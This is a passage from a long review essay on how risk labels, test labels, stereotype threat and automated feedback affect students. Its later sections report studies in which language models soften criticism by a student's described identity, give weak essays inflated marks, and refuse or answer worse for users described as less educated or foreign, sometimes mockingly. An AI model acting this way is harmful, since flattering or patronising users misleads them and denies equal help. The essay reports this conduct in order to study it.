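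| Per 1,000 pupils | Black pupils | White pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 750 | 940 |
| Received the high-risk label | 300 | 50 |
| Received the label but graduated | 180 | 37 |
| Share of labels that were false alarms | 60% | 74% |
| Share of graduates who had the label | 24% | 4% |

The label is wrong more often for White pupils who receive it than for Black pupils who do, but among pupils who will graduate, Black pupils are six times as likely as White pupils to be labelled. The last row matters more for the psychological effects of labelling because it shows how likely a pupil who will graduate is to have to live with the label. How often the label is wrong matters more for deciding who gets help. Perdomo and colleagues warn that if schools had simply started with the lowest scores, White pupils would have received help before other pupils who were equally likely to drop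 out. Officials who classify jobseekers face the same choice between measures.

### How students and the state reacted

Townsend and Newton, who are Black, learned about the system only when Feathers contacted them. Townsend objected to software that could make people "feel less than" and wanted the state to improve schools in poorer areas instead. Newton wrote that the words "high risk" do not motivate anyone to graduate. He was president of the school's Black Student Union, worked three jobs and was taking three advanced courses.

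Neither student mentions seeing a score of their own, so their article shows how two successful students reacted to the idea of the label. It does not show how the label affected a struggling student. Townsend also describes low expectations from her counsellor, who would not recommend her for advanced courses after her grades fluctuated. This had no apparent connection with the software. She applied because Newton and her parents encouraged her, and she enjoyed the courses.

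The state defended the system by saying it used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present", PBS Wisconsin reported. According to *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023), a spokesman later said the department had heard concerns for some time and was considering changes. In the same article, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said that using race might violate students' civil rights if the labels stigmatised them without raising graduation rates.

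The department withdrew the data the next month. In a letter to school districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) called this a pause to explore tools that would meet current needs. The investigation may have prompted the decision, but the letter mentioned neither race nor The Markup, so the timing is the only evidence.

### Whether the label changed graduation

To test whether the labels worked, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just below the cut-off, who received the high-risk label, with almost identical pupils just above it, who were labelled moderate risk. Among 1,888 pupils within one point of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 11.6 points. Receiving a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, which was also compatible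 with no effect.

This is the best available evidence on whether the labels led staff to give up on pupils, and it is fairly reassuring. If lower expectations did harm some pupils, extra help for others probably offset most of the harm. But the comparison covers only pupils near the cut-off, most of whom were likely to graduate, so it can't show how a very low score affected a pupil. It also doesn't measure confidence or distress, and it would miss any harm to a pupil who graduated on time after teachers had set them easier work for four years.

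Some pupils counted as false alarms may have graduated only because the label brought them help, in which case the warning was correct. Even at the top of the estimate's range, though, the label accounts for about 12 graduates in every 100 pupils, so most of the 70 would have graduated without it.

### Predicting from the school instead of the pupil

The state might not have needed individual labels. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as size, average test scores and local income. Of the 11 percent of pupils the first model rated most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent for the second model. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income that a pupil's school is already a strong predictor of dropping out. Five of the state's more than 500 schools account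 for a tenth of its dropouts.

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that helping the pupils chosen by the school model would raise graduation just as much as helping those chosen by the individual model. This assumes that help adds the same few percentage points to almost any pupil's chance of graduating. In their test data of about 40,000 pupils, the individual model would have identified about 1,700 future non-graduates and the school model about 1,400. That difference matters if tutoring or counselling works only for pupils who would otherwise drop out. But the pupils chosen by school had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help.

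The school model would also overlook struggling pupils at successful schools. About 10 percent of pupils fell outside its high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. But a state can give a school smaller classes or more counsellors without using a child's race or telling any teacher that a particular child will probably fail.

### Labels that students see

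After each state test, Massachusetts sends families a report with a score and a label. In *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011) studied the state's mathematics tests, whose labels then ran from "Warning" or "Failing" through "Needs Improvement" and "Proficient" to "Advanced". They compared low-income students at urban schools who had scored just above and just below each cut-off. They considered only labels without official consequences, so missing "Advanced" by one point changed only the label a student received.

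Tenth-graders who just reached "Advanced" were 5.1 percentage points more likely to go to college than those who just missed it. Fewer than 60 percent of students near that cut-off went. Eighth-graders who scored just above "Warning" were 2.1 percentage points more likely to go, from a base of 38 percent, but this result was not quite statistically significant. The line between "Needs Improvement" and "Proficient" made no detectable difference, and neither did reaching "Advanced" in eighth grade.

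The labels had more influence on students with lower ambitions. Among tenth-graders who had said in a survey before the test that they did not intend to go to a four-year college, the "Advanced" label raised college attendance from about 39 to 49 percent. It had no apparent effect on students who already planned to go. Papay and colleagues take this as a sign that the students themselves responded to the label, because teachers would seldom have known students' plans.

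Comparing students on either side of a cut-off cannot show whether the better label encouraged students or the worse one discouraged them, so Papay and colleagues also looked at students' earlier results. The "Warning" label made no difference to eighth-graders who had received it before, but it did affect those who had previously done better, which suggests that it discouraged them. The "Advanced" label seemed mainly to encourage students who had not had it before. The "Warning" finding fits the pattern among Swedish girls, where diagnoses rose among those somewhat below the middle but not among the weakest. In both cases, an unexpected low result may do more harm than a familiar one.

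The main result is less certain than it looks because Papay and colleagues tested five cut-offs. If labels had no effect, there would still be roughly an 11 percent chance of at least one result as strong as the one for "Advanced". Brownstein (2023), in *The Effect of Test Score Performance Labels on Post-Secondary Educational Outcomes*, repeated the analysis with about 717,000 eleventh-graders in Michigan and found no evidence of a large effect. A few estimates were statistically significant, but almost all changed when he used a narrower or wider range of scores around the cut-off. He looked at six outcomes for each of four cut-offs, so one or two significant estimates would be likely by chance.

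Michigan tested students a year later, when some may already have settled their plans, though Brownstein had expected news closer to graduation to matter more. His data also covered all kinds of students, but he examined economically disadvantaged ones separately.

Low labels can even help students. Brownstein describes a Danish study by Beuchert and colleagues in which third-graders who narrowly fell into a lower category in mathematics scored 0.06 standard deviations higher three years later than those who narrowly avoided it. The effect was largest at the lowest cut-off. Danish parents saw the label without the underlying score, and may have responded by helping their children or asking the school to help. Parents of a nine-year-old have more time to do this than parents of a teenager about to choose a college.

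A label such as "Needs Improvement" also differs from a prediction because it describes work on one past test, and the student can do better next time. A prediction of "high risk of dropping out" combines years of records with facts such as family income, and a pupil who reads it learns what other people expect. No pupils in these studies saw such a prediction, so the effect of the Wisconsin label on a pupil who saw it is unknown.

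### Risk dashboards at university

University advisers sometimes discuss risk data with students directly. Lonn, Aguilar and Teasley (2015), in *Investigating student motivation in the context of a learning analytics intervention*, followed students in a summer bridge programme preparing them for university, while their advisers used a risk dashboard. A 2014 commentary on the study, on a website run by Athabasca University, reports that students' seeing their own data was generally associated with lower intrinsic motivation. The suggested reason is that the data shifted their attention from mastering the subject to how well they were performing.

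That would fit feedback intervention theory, but the dashboard may not be the cause. Advisers may have spent more time going over the data with struggling students, who might have lost interest anyway. In a comment below the piece, another researcher mentions a study in Japan in which students became keener to blog in English when they could compare themselves with their class.

Other research on student dashboards is inconclusive. *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (2023) reviews 38 studies, only six of which measured motivation. The two large positive effects, both about *d* = 0.8, came from trials with 26 and 31 students. Studies with more than 100 students mostly found effects close to zero, some slightly positive and some slightly negative.

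Dashboards can also be wrong about what a student has done. In 32 interviews about Student Explorer, a warning system at the University of Michigan, students, advisers and developers widely doubted that its data were completely accurate, according to *Taking Student Data For Granted*. An adviser who knows the student can talk with them and correct for an assignment missing from the data, but a student who sees the warning alone may not realise that the data are incomplete.

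### Trials that combined warnings with help

Randomised trials provide the best case for early warning systems. In 2014 the US Department of Education began one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, and assigned about half the schools to introduce an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that chronic absence fell slightly within a year, while suspensions and the share of students with low average grades did not change. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that the trial pointed to fewer failed courses. A second trial, over two years in 41 schools, had similar results.

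The first trial tested the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System, in which staff review the warnings, arrange support for flagged students and check whether it is working. Many schools found this hard to put into practice, which may explain why the benefits were small. Because the schools introduced the warnings and the support together, the trials cannot show how much each contributed. They suggest that a warning is unlikely to worsen attendance on average when adults act on it, but they did not measure the effect on students who receive a warning without support.

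An experiment in Mexico City, which Brownstein also summarises, gave students their scores directly, including low ones, and still had good results. Bobba and Frisancho randomly assigned schools in poor neighbourhoods to one of three conditions: a mock entrance exam with scores, the same exam without scores, or no mock exam. After seeing their scores, strong students were more likely to choose academic schools and weak students vocational ones. Their on-time graduation rate was 8 percentage points higher than in schools that had no mock exam. A low score may be less discouraging if students receive it while they can still choose a more suitable path.

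### Early warning systems in 2026

By 2015 more than half of American public schools had some kind of early warning system, according to a federal survey that Perdomo and colleagues cite. Wisconsin's statewide system had not returned by August 2026, when the state's website still carried the October 2023 notice in which officials told districts to use their own data to prevent dropouts. Districts may still be labeling pupils, with less outside scrutiny than the state system received.

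Universities also continue to use prediction. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) describes a summer programme at Georgia State University for students who might otherwise struggle. The university identifies some of them by combining its usual admission criteria with predictive analytics, and offers them admission on condition that they attend the programme. These students can probably guess that the university has doubts about them, but the doubts come with an offer of admission and a course designed to help.

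## Stereotype threat: the original experiments and the large replications

The students in the previous cases reacted to a score or label they had already received. According to the theory of stereotype threat, an assessment can do harm earlier, because the fear of confirming a negative stereotype lowers performance during the test. Automated tests might provoke that fear through ordinary features such as a form that asks for race or gender, or an introduction that calls the test a measure of ability. The theory rests on small experiments with Black students in the 1990s. Much larger experiments on girls' and women's performance in mathematics have since found almost no effect, while the evidence on Black students is still limited.

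### The 1995 experiments

Steele and Aronson (1995), in *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*, gave Black and White students at Stanford very difficult verbal questions. In the first experiment, with 114 students, they told one group that this was a "genuine test of your verbal abilities and limitations". They told a second group that they were studying how people solve problems and would not evaluate anyone's ability. They told a third group the same, but also presented the test as a challenge.

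After adjustment for earlier test scores, Black students who thought the test measured their ability did worse than those in either of the other groups. The theory also predicts that the instruction should affect Black students more than White students, but that difference was not statistically significant. It was significant in the second experiment, which had 40 women, ten in each group. Black women who expected a test of ability answered about 12 questions in 25 minutes, compared with 19 for those who did not expect one.

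In a third experiment, the students prepared for a test but did not take it. Only 25 percent of the Black students who expected the test to measure ability stated their race on a form, compared with all of the students in the other groups.

Steele and Aronson based the design of their fourth experiment on this result. They told all 44 students that the test did not measure ability, but half received a form whose last question asked for their race. Black students who were asked did worse than Black students who were not. In a follow-up with 20 Black students, those asked about race solved 4.4 questions on average and the others 7.7. Those asked were also more anxious, scoring 48.5 against 40.5 on a scale from 20 to 80.

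The gap in the follow-up is an effect size of about *d* = 1, which is very large for a single question on a form. With ten people in each group, only an effect of about 0.94 or more would have been statistically significant, so experiments this small can detect a modest effect only when chance exaggerates it.

### The adjustment for earlier test scores

Steele and Aronson adjusted their results for the students' scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. In the second experiment, the White students averaged 655 on the verbal section and the Black students 603, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Many writers have nevertheless reported that Black and White students did equally well once the threat was gone.

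Suppose that each additional 100 SAT points predicts four more correct answers on the new test. The 52-point gap would then predict a difference of about two answers. If the White students averaged 12 and the Black students 10 without threat, their adjusted scores would be equal, even though their actual scores still differed by two answers. If the threat then lowered the Black students' average to 7, the adjusted gap would be three answers. The experiments can therefore show that threat widens an existing gap, but not that removing threat closes it.

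Tomeh and Sackett (2022), in *On the Continued Misinterpretation of Stereotype Threat*, checked 94 journal articles from 2005 to 2019 that described this comparison and found that 59 got it wrong, as did 7 of 17 psychology textbooks. Steele and Aronson had described their results correctly. A test developer who believes the incorrect version might expect a change of wording to remove score differences that come from years of unequal schooling.

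Stereotype threat could also have lowered the SAT scores. Steele and Aronson thought this unlikely because such strong students would not have found the SAT very frustrating.

### Worry and working memory

The proposed mechanism begins with a hard question. Anyone may find it frustrating, but a member of a stereotyped group may also wonder whether their difficulty confirms the stereotype. The person only needs to know about the stereotype, not believe it. Their attention then shifts between the question and the worry, so they work more slowly and make more mistakes. This resembles Kluger and DeNisi's prediction that thoughts about the self interfere with complex tasks.

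Later researchers focused on working memory, the small amount of information that people can hold in mind while they use it. Schmader and Johns's *Converging Evidence That Stereotype Threat Reduces Working Memory Capacity* reports three experiments in which reminders of negative stereotypes reduced working memory capacity among women and Latinos. In the third experiment, this reduction statistically accounted for women's lower mathematics scores.

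Other evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Using questionnaires, Steele and Aronson found no increase in distracting thoughts in the first two experiments, and found that anxiety rose in the follow-up but not in the second experiment. FORRT's *The role of prevention focus under stereotype threat*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt in 2019 to repeat a related study. The replication used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters while ignoring its meaning, and stereotype threat did not affect their performance.

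Steele and Aronson also tested whether low expectations alone could explain their results. Just before an ability test, an experimenter asked students for their SAT scores and told some they would have trouble with the test and others they would have little trouble. Neither remark had a significant effect. The experiment was small, but it does not support the idea that a discouraging prediction is enough to lower performance on the next test.

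### Larger experiments on women and mathematics

In *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (2018), Flore, Mulder and Wicherts tested 2,064 Dutch pupils, most of them 13 or 14 years old, in their own classrooms. They published their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most favorable analysis after seeing the results. Half the pupils read that boys and girls had performed differently on the test in the past, and the other half read that they had performed equally well. After a correction for guessing, girls in the first group scored 9.10 on average and girls in the second scored 9.31, a difference of *d* = −0.05.

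The result was the same for the ten easiest and the ten hardest questions. Girls who were anxious about mathematics, cared about the subject or identified strongly with their gender were no more affected than other girls. Earlier studies of schoolgirls had suggested an average effect of about −0.22, which is outside the range compatible with the Dutch data.

The most direct test is an experiment in *Knowing is half the battle* (Johns, Schmader and Martens, 2005). The researchers gave students difficult mathematics problems and described them either as a problem-solving task or as a mathematics test that compared the sexes. They also taught a third group about stereotype threat before the test, to see whether understanding the effect would protect women from it. Women did much worse when they thought they were taking a test that compared the sexes, but the explanation helped.

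*Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt and colleagues, 2026) describes eight direct replications with 1,502 participants. Women scored lower than men overall (*d* = −0.37), but the threatening description made practically no difference to women's scores.

Laboratory tests have no consequences for students, so researchers have also experimented with real exams. In the 1990s Stricker and Ward asked half the students taking an American calculus exam to state their ethnicity and gender before the exam and half afterwards. Women who were asked beforehand did slightly worse. Stricker and Ward considered the effect too small to matter, but Danaher and Crandall calculated from the same data that more than 4,700 additional women a year would earn college credit if all students were asked afterwards.

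Inglis and O'Hagan (2022), in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, tried the same change in a British mathematics competition. They analysed the results of 1,169 pupils at five schools, whose answer sheets had the gender question at either the start or the end. Girls who stated their gender first did slightly better than girls who stated it last, although chance could easily explain the difference.

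| Experiment | Members of the stereotyped group | Effect of threat (*d*) | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steele and Aronson, follow-up | 20 | −1.05 | −2.0 to −0.1 |
| Johns and colleagues | 45 | −0.82 | −1.45 to −0.18 |
| Flore and colleagues | 1,036 | −0.05 | −0.18 to 0.07 |
| Inglis and O'Hagan | 719 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 |
| Stoevenbelt and colleagues | 822 | −0.01 | −0.15 to 0.14 |

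The ranges for the 2005 experiment and its replication do not even overlap.

In 2019, Shewach, Sackett and Quint pooled more than 200 studies of adults and found a larger average effect. According to Tomeh and Sackett, people scored 0.31 standard deviations lower under threat, but only 0.14 lower in studies with conditions like those of real tests. Correcting for unpublished studies reduced the estimate further. PsyPost's *Largest meta analysis to date* reports that blatant statements about a group had stronger effects than subtle cues, and that test-takers seldom encounter such statements before a real exam.

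An effect of 0.14 would still matter to people near a pass mark. If 30 percent of a group would fail without threat, about 35 percent would fail with it. The Dutch and eight-laboratory results are only just compatible with an effect that large.

### Weak tests, changed times and susceptible groups

The psychologist Mary Murphy replies in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* that many replications did not create the conditions for stereotype threat. She says people must worry about the stereotype, care about their result, and take a test that pushes them to the limit of their ability.

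This is a fair objection to parts of the Dutch study. The test did not count towards the pupils' grades, and girls solved more than half the questions. Few of them thought boys were better at such tests, so the stereotype may not have worried them much. The British competition offered certificates and a place in later rounds, but its only cue was a routine question.

The objection is weaker against the eight laboratories, because they repeated an experiment that defenders had accepted as evidence. If its conditions were too weak to cause an effect, the original result needs another explanation. *A Multiverse Meta-Analysis of Stereotype Threat for Women* (Schreier, 2025), a master's thesis covering 92 studies and 11,608 women, found that task difficulty and how much participants cared about the subject did little to explain which studies found an effect. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability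 in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the eight replications, argues that the theory's supporters have to state its conditions in advance. Otherwise they can explain away any failed replication.

Murphy also argues that society has changed, citing a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect on women's mathematics scores shrank as stereotypes about women improved, while effects related to race persisted. Schreier found a similar decline for women. The average effect across all years was −0.18, but the most recent studies showed no effect or a positive one. The effect would also appear to decline if early studies had exaggerated it and later studies had larger samples. Booth (2025), in *An investigation of stereotype threat as an insight into the replication crisis*, found that sample sizes grew between 2001 and 2023, though most other aspects of the methods did not improve significantly.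 Schreier also found that less precise studies contributed disproportionately to the average harm, which better attitudes towards women would not by themselves explain.

The defenders' best argument is that most of the large replications studied women and mathematics, so they provide little evidence about Black students and intelligence. Alston, Darity and colleagues repeated the earlier procedure at a historically Black university and found no effect, whether a Black woman or a White man ran the experiment, but students there may feel less exposed to the stereotype than Black students at Stanford. A joint study planned by the Psychological Science Accelerator, a research network, would be a far better test than any so far. *PSA005* aims to recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites and to compare several ways of raising and lowering the threat.

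Murphy distinguishes the experience of stereotype threat from its effect on performance. She describes nine studies with more than 8,500 people in which worries about how others see one's group were almost universal. A reader commenting on her article objects that this changes the definition, since the 1995 theory was about confirming the stereotype. The distinction is still useful for understanding distress, because a student can feel anxious throughout a test and still do well. The replications of test scores do not rule that out, and they do not test the theory's prediction that students who face the threat for years will protect themselves by ceasing to care about school.

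### Demographic questions and the word "ability"

On this evidence, moving a gender question to the end of an automated mathematics test is unlikely to raise girls' scores. For race, the small laboratory experiments found large effects, but Replication Index notes that Stricker and Ward's experiments with real tests did not reproduce them. Asking about race after the test takes almost no effort, so it is still a sensible precaution until the results of the larger study of Black students are available.

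A separate reason to keep such answers away from the software that writes the feedback is that language models can give students different feedback depending on their identity. An organisation that needs the answers to check its test for bias can store them separately.

Whatever one thinks of stereotype threat, calling a test a measure of ability is hard to defend. A score on one essay is weak evidence of ability, and pupils may take the label as a reason to judge themselves. "This exercise checks whether you support your claims with evidence" is more accurate. But the description has to be true, so a college that uses the result for admission can't call the test a practice exercise to calm people down.

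### Criticism with high standards and an assurance

Steele and his colleagues also looked for a way to criticise work without provoking mistrust. A Black student who receives harsh comments from a White teacher may not know whether they reflect the essay or the teacher's prejudice. Praise is also ambiguous, because the teacher may be praising weak work out of low expectations. "Wise feedback" combines the criticism with a message that the teacher is applying high standards and believes this student can meet them.

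In 1999, Cohen, Steele and Ross tested how Black and White students responded to critical feedback. The students wrote about a favourite teacher and attached a photograph, so they knew the reviewer could see their race. After criticism alone, Black students saw more bias in the reviewer and were less motivated to revise than White students. Adding general praise helped somewhat, but criticism worked best when the reviewer also invoked high standards and assured the student that they could meet them.

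Yeager and colleagues tested the method in schools in 2014. Seventh-graders received their teacher's comments on an essay with a handwritten note. Half of the notes said the teacher had high expectations and knew the pupil could meet them, while the others said only that the comments were feedback. Among Black pupils, about 70 percent of those who got the high-expectations note revised the essay, compared with about 17 percent of those who got the other note. The difference was smaller among White pupils. In a second experiment, where everyone had to revise, the high-expectations note led to better final drafts.

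The first school experiment had only 44 pupils, half of them Black, so one or two pupils could shift the percentages considerably. Results from the four samples in Fong and colleagues' meta-analysis also favoured this kind of comment, but they cannot show how large the benefit would be in ordinary schools. The history of stereotype threat research is a reason to be cautious about a large effect from such a small experiment.

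An assurance from software is also harder to believe. The teachers' notes were not individual judgements, because the researchers had assigned them at random, but the pupils did not know that. They could believe that someone who had read their work had confidence in them. A pupil who sees the same sentence under every essay, or on a classmate's screen, has no reason to believe it. Consistent with this, Liu and Shi found that students felt less cared for when they knew a machine had written the comments.

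Software can honestly state its criteria and point to evidence, such as that the pupil supported a claim well in one paragraph and could do the same in the next. It could also report how many pupils with a similar first draft reached the standard after revising, if that figure is accurate and encouraging. A promise of success may only make the next failure more painful for a pupil who is unlikely to succeed without more teaching.

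Schools could test this by giving all pupils the same automated comments and randomly assigning each pupil to receive no assurance, an assurance from the software, or an assurance from a teacher who has read the essay. They would need nearly 400 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of pupils who revise.

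## Language models that soften or change feedback according to the student

A language model can give different feedback on the same essay depending on how the prompt describes its author. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) found that models gave more praise and less criticism when the student was described as, for example, Black, female or unmotivated, but more correction when the student was described as a low achiever. Other studies from 2026 show that models tend to give weak work higher marks than people do. Softer feedback or generous marks could leave struggling students with too good an impression of their work, but nobody has yet followed students to see whether this harms them.

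### The same essays with different descriptions

Tan and colleagues used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a school principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars was a natural landform. Four models, all now old, commented on every essay: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

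In the basic prompt, the researchers asked the model to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments that would help the student revise. They then added one sentence about the student, using eight descriptions in turn. For six of these, they also tried a contrasting description, such as "male" instead of "female".

The researchers compared how often each word appeared in the feedback under different descriptions of the student. They kept words that appeared at least 30 times and whose frequency differed by more than chance would explain, and picked the 20 most distinctive for each description. They then measured what share of the feedback those 20 words made up, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic.

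| Description added | Examples of distinctive words | Share without the description | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | "should", "spelling", "unclear" | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| English language learner | "verb", "tense", "mistake" | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | "great", "let's", "simpler" | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | "great", "powerful", "stereotype" | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | "English", "family", "cultural" | 1.7% | 3.7% |
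| Asian | "respect", "culture", "academic" | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | "love", "empathy", "wonderful" | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | "let's", "love", "interesting" | 5.8% | 10.1% |

The focus of the criticism also varied with the pupil. Comments for English language learners dealt more with grammar and less with evidence and argument. Comments for pupils with a learning disability dealt more with shortening sentences and less with reasoning. Words such as "evidence", "unclear" and "grammar" appeared less often when the prompt described the pupil as Black than when it described the pupil as White.

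Low achievers received short corrections, often of spelling, while high achievers were told that their arguments were "compelling" and had "potential". This is the opposite of softening, but it may reflect equally low expectations of low achievers, and correcting the spelling does not improve a weak argument.

Tan and colleagues chose the words because they were common under each description, then counted them in the same feedback, so the percentages were bound to show some increase. Word counts also cannot show how many comments were praise, since a comment that begins with "great" might go on to criticise. The examples the researchers quote support their reading, but a count of the real weaknesses each version pointed out would be better evidence.

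Few teachers would type a pupil's race into a prompt. When the researchers gave only a name that suggested race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Software connected to school records poses a greater risk because it could add a pupil's achievement, disability status or background to the prompt without the teacher noticing.

The models may have learned these patterns from people. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority students and held back criticism for fear of seeming racist.

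### Higher marks for weak essays

Students already ask language models to judge their essays, including before important assessments, according to ai@cam, a University of Cambridge programme. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested how far the models' marks can be trusted in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They collected 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked, and in March 2026 had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them again. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model, and the rest to measure agreement with the staff's marks.

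The three models' combined marks fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63 percent of assignments at Cambridge, 53 percent at Nottingham and 35 percent at Manchester Metropolitan. The errors followed a clear pattern:

| Human mark (out of 100) | Average difference of the machine mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

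On average, the models gave slightly lower marks than people did, but their marks clustered around 61. When human markers scored one essay ten points above another, the models' marks typically differed by less than three points. At that rate, an essay that deserved 35, a fail, would get about 53, a comfortable pass.

Part of this pattern would appear even with a second human marker. Some essays get less than 50 because the first marker was unusually strict, and a second marker would usually be kinder to them. If two people's marks correlate at 0.7, which is within the range that earlier British studies found, and the average is about 63, an essay that got 45 from the first person would get about 50 from the second. This effect could account for nearly half of the models' apparent generosity to weak essays, though it probably accounts for less in this study because the universities had moderated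 the marks. It also cannot explain why the models' marks were less spread out, with a standard deviation between 46 and 83 percent of the human one.

A student who asks a second chatbot is likely to get the same false reassurance. All three models erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors were independent. Warning the models not to bunch their marks did not make any of them more accurate. Corsi and colleagues could correct the models' slight overall strictness by adding a few points to every mark, but stretching the marks to match the human spread also magnified the other errors.

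The machine marks were also more closely tied to writing style. They correlated with 20 of 33 features such as vocabulary and sentence complexity, while the human marks correlated with five. A marker like this could mark a fluent essay with little content too high and a good essay in plain English too low, so students writing in a second language may not benefit from the generous marking at all.

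Kay, Rutherford and colleagues found similar bunching of marks in bioscience in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026). They gave 50 first-year essays to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, with four sets of instructions and seven marking criteria. The models gave weak essays higher marks than human markers had, and strong essays lower ones. Their average marks were usually higher than the human average, unlike those in the Cambridge-led study. Times Higher Education reported a 40-point difference between the human and machine marks for one essay (*AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, 2026). Only one academic had marked each essay, so some of the differences may be human error.

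Classroom results are similar. *When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?* (Yildirim-Erbasli, Ilgun Dibek and colleagues, 2026) describes a psychology course in which a ChatGPT-based program set and marked essay questions in four quizzes. Its agreement with the instructor ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. The program was more generous than the instructor to weak answers and stricter with strong ones. About three-quarters of the students found its feedback helpful, but only 35 percent thought its marking was fair, and 92 percent preferred the instructor's marking. Students who distrust the program's marks may be less likely to be misled when those marks are too generous.

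The problem seems to depend on the task. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that some models gave high marks to physics solutions that a person would give almost no marks, although newer models designed for step-by-step reasoning did better. ChatGPT wrote all the solutions, so students' mistakes might produce different results. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared how newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked exam questions, essays and graphs. They concluded that machine marking is valid only to the extent that markers can check the work against explicit criteria.

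Models may also do better when they compare essays instead of scoring each one. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that two people agree about 85 percent of the time on which of two pieces of children's writing is better, and that AI agrees with people 82 to 83 percent of the time. Christodoulou and Wheadon work for No More Marking, which runs assessments of this kind, so they have an interest in the result. Their method avoids the bunching of scores because the model never chooses a number. But a weak writer can't learn from a ranking whether the essay would pass or what to change.

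### Worse answers for less educated users

Models can also treat people differently when they ask for facts instead of feedback. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the person asking. In one experiment the descriptions were nearly identical except for education and country. These are the shares of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly, with refusals counted as failures:

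| User described | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 96% | 96% | 89% |
| Highly educated American | 95% | 94% | 67% |
| Less educated American | 96% | 92% | 74% |
| Highly educated Iranian | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Less educated Iranian | 95% | 69% | 66% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points when the user was described as a less educated Iranian, but hardly at all when the user was described as a highly educated one. GPT-4 showed no such pattern here, though it did slightly worse for less educated users in a separate experiment with other descriptions. Llama's results are harder to interpret because it did almost as badly for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian. Including any description at all may have lowered its accuracy.

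Claude also refused to answer 11 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 4 percent when it had no description of the user. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44 percent of the ones given to less educated users. In some replies, Claude imitated the broken English of the user's description.

That imitation suggests one possible explanation, which is that the model treated the descriptions as parts to play because many were caricatures, such as a villager who loves fishing and whose "book learning" is weak. Real users usually reveal their education gradually, through how they write or what a chatbot remembers from earlier conversations, rather than by introducing themselves this way.

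It is unclear whether current models still do this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their paper at a conference in March 2026, but they tested models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer ones. The closest evidence is *The Personalization Trap* (2025), which studies how user profiles affect models' reasoning about emotions. It reports systematic effects of gender, age, religion and ethnicity, but apparently no effects of education, income or disability in three models, including Llama 4 Maverick. That comparison used a different task and only ten profiles for each category, so it is weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

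### From inflated praise to an unexpected failure

Suppose a student shows a chatbot a draft that would fail. The chatbot praises it and suggests a mark of 53. The student sees no reason to rewrite the argument, hands in the essay and gets 35. The student may take this unexpected failure harder than an honest warning a week earlier, when there was still time to revise.

Corsi and colleagues found that language models gave weak essays marks that were too high, but they did not test whether generous marks came with softer comments. In a separate study, Tan and colleagues compared comments without marks and found that some descriptions of a student led models to give more praise and less criticism.

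There is some evidence that students who are told their work is fine stop improving it. In the study by Li, Hsu and colleagues, for example, programming students learned less when the autograder marked a wrong answer as right. The effect might be weaker for inflated essay marks, because they are less definite errors.

The last step is an inference. The results from Sweden and Massachusetts suggested that unexpected bad news may do more harm, but nobody in those studies had received inflated feedback beforehand. A student might also dismiss the failure, reasoning that the chatbot had praised the essay and the teacher could be wrong.

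In *"That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!"*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) tested the effects of inflated praise on 240 Dutch children aged 8 to 12. Each child copied a Van Gogh painting and then received a note that supposedly came from a professional painter. The note called the drawing "incredibly beautiful", called it "beautiful", or contained no praise. Afterwards the children chose between easy pictures to copy and harder ones from which they might learn more.

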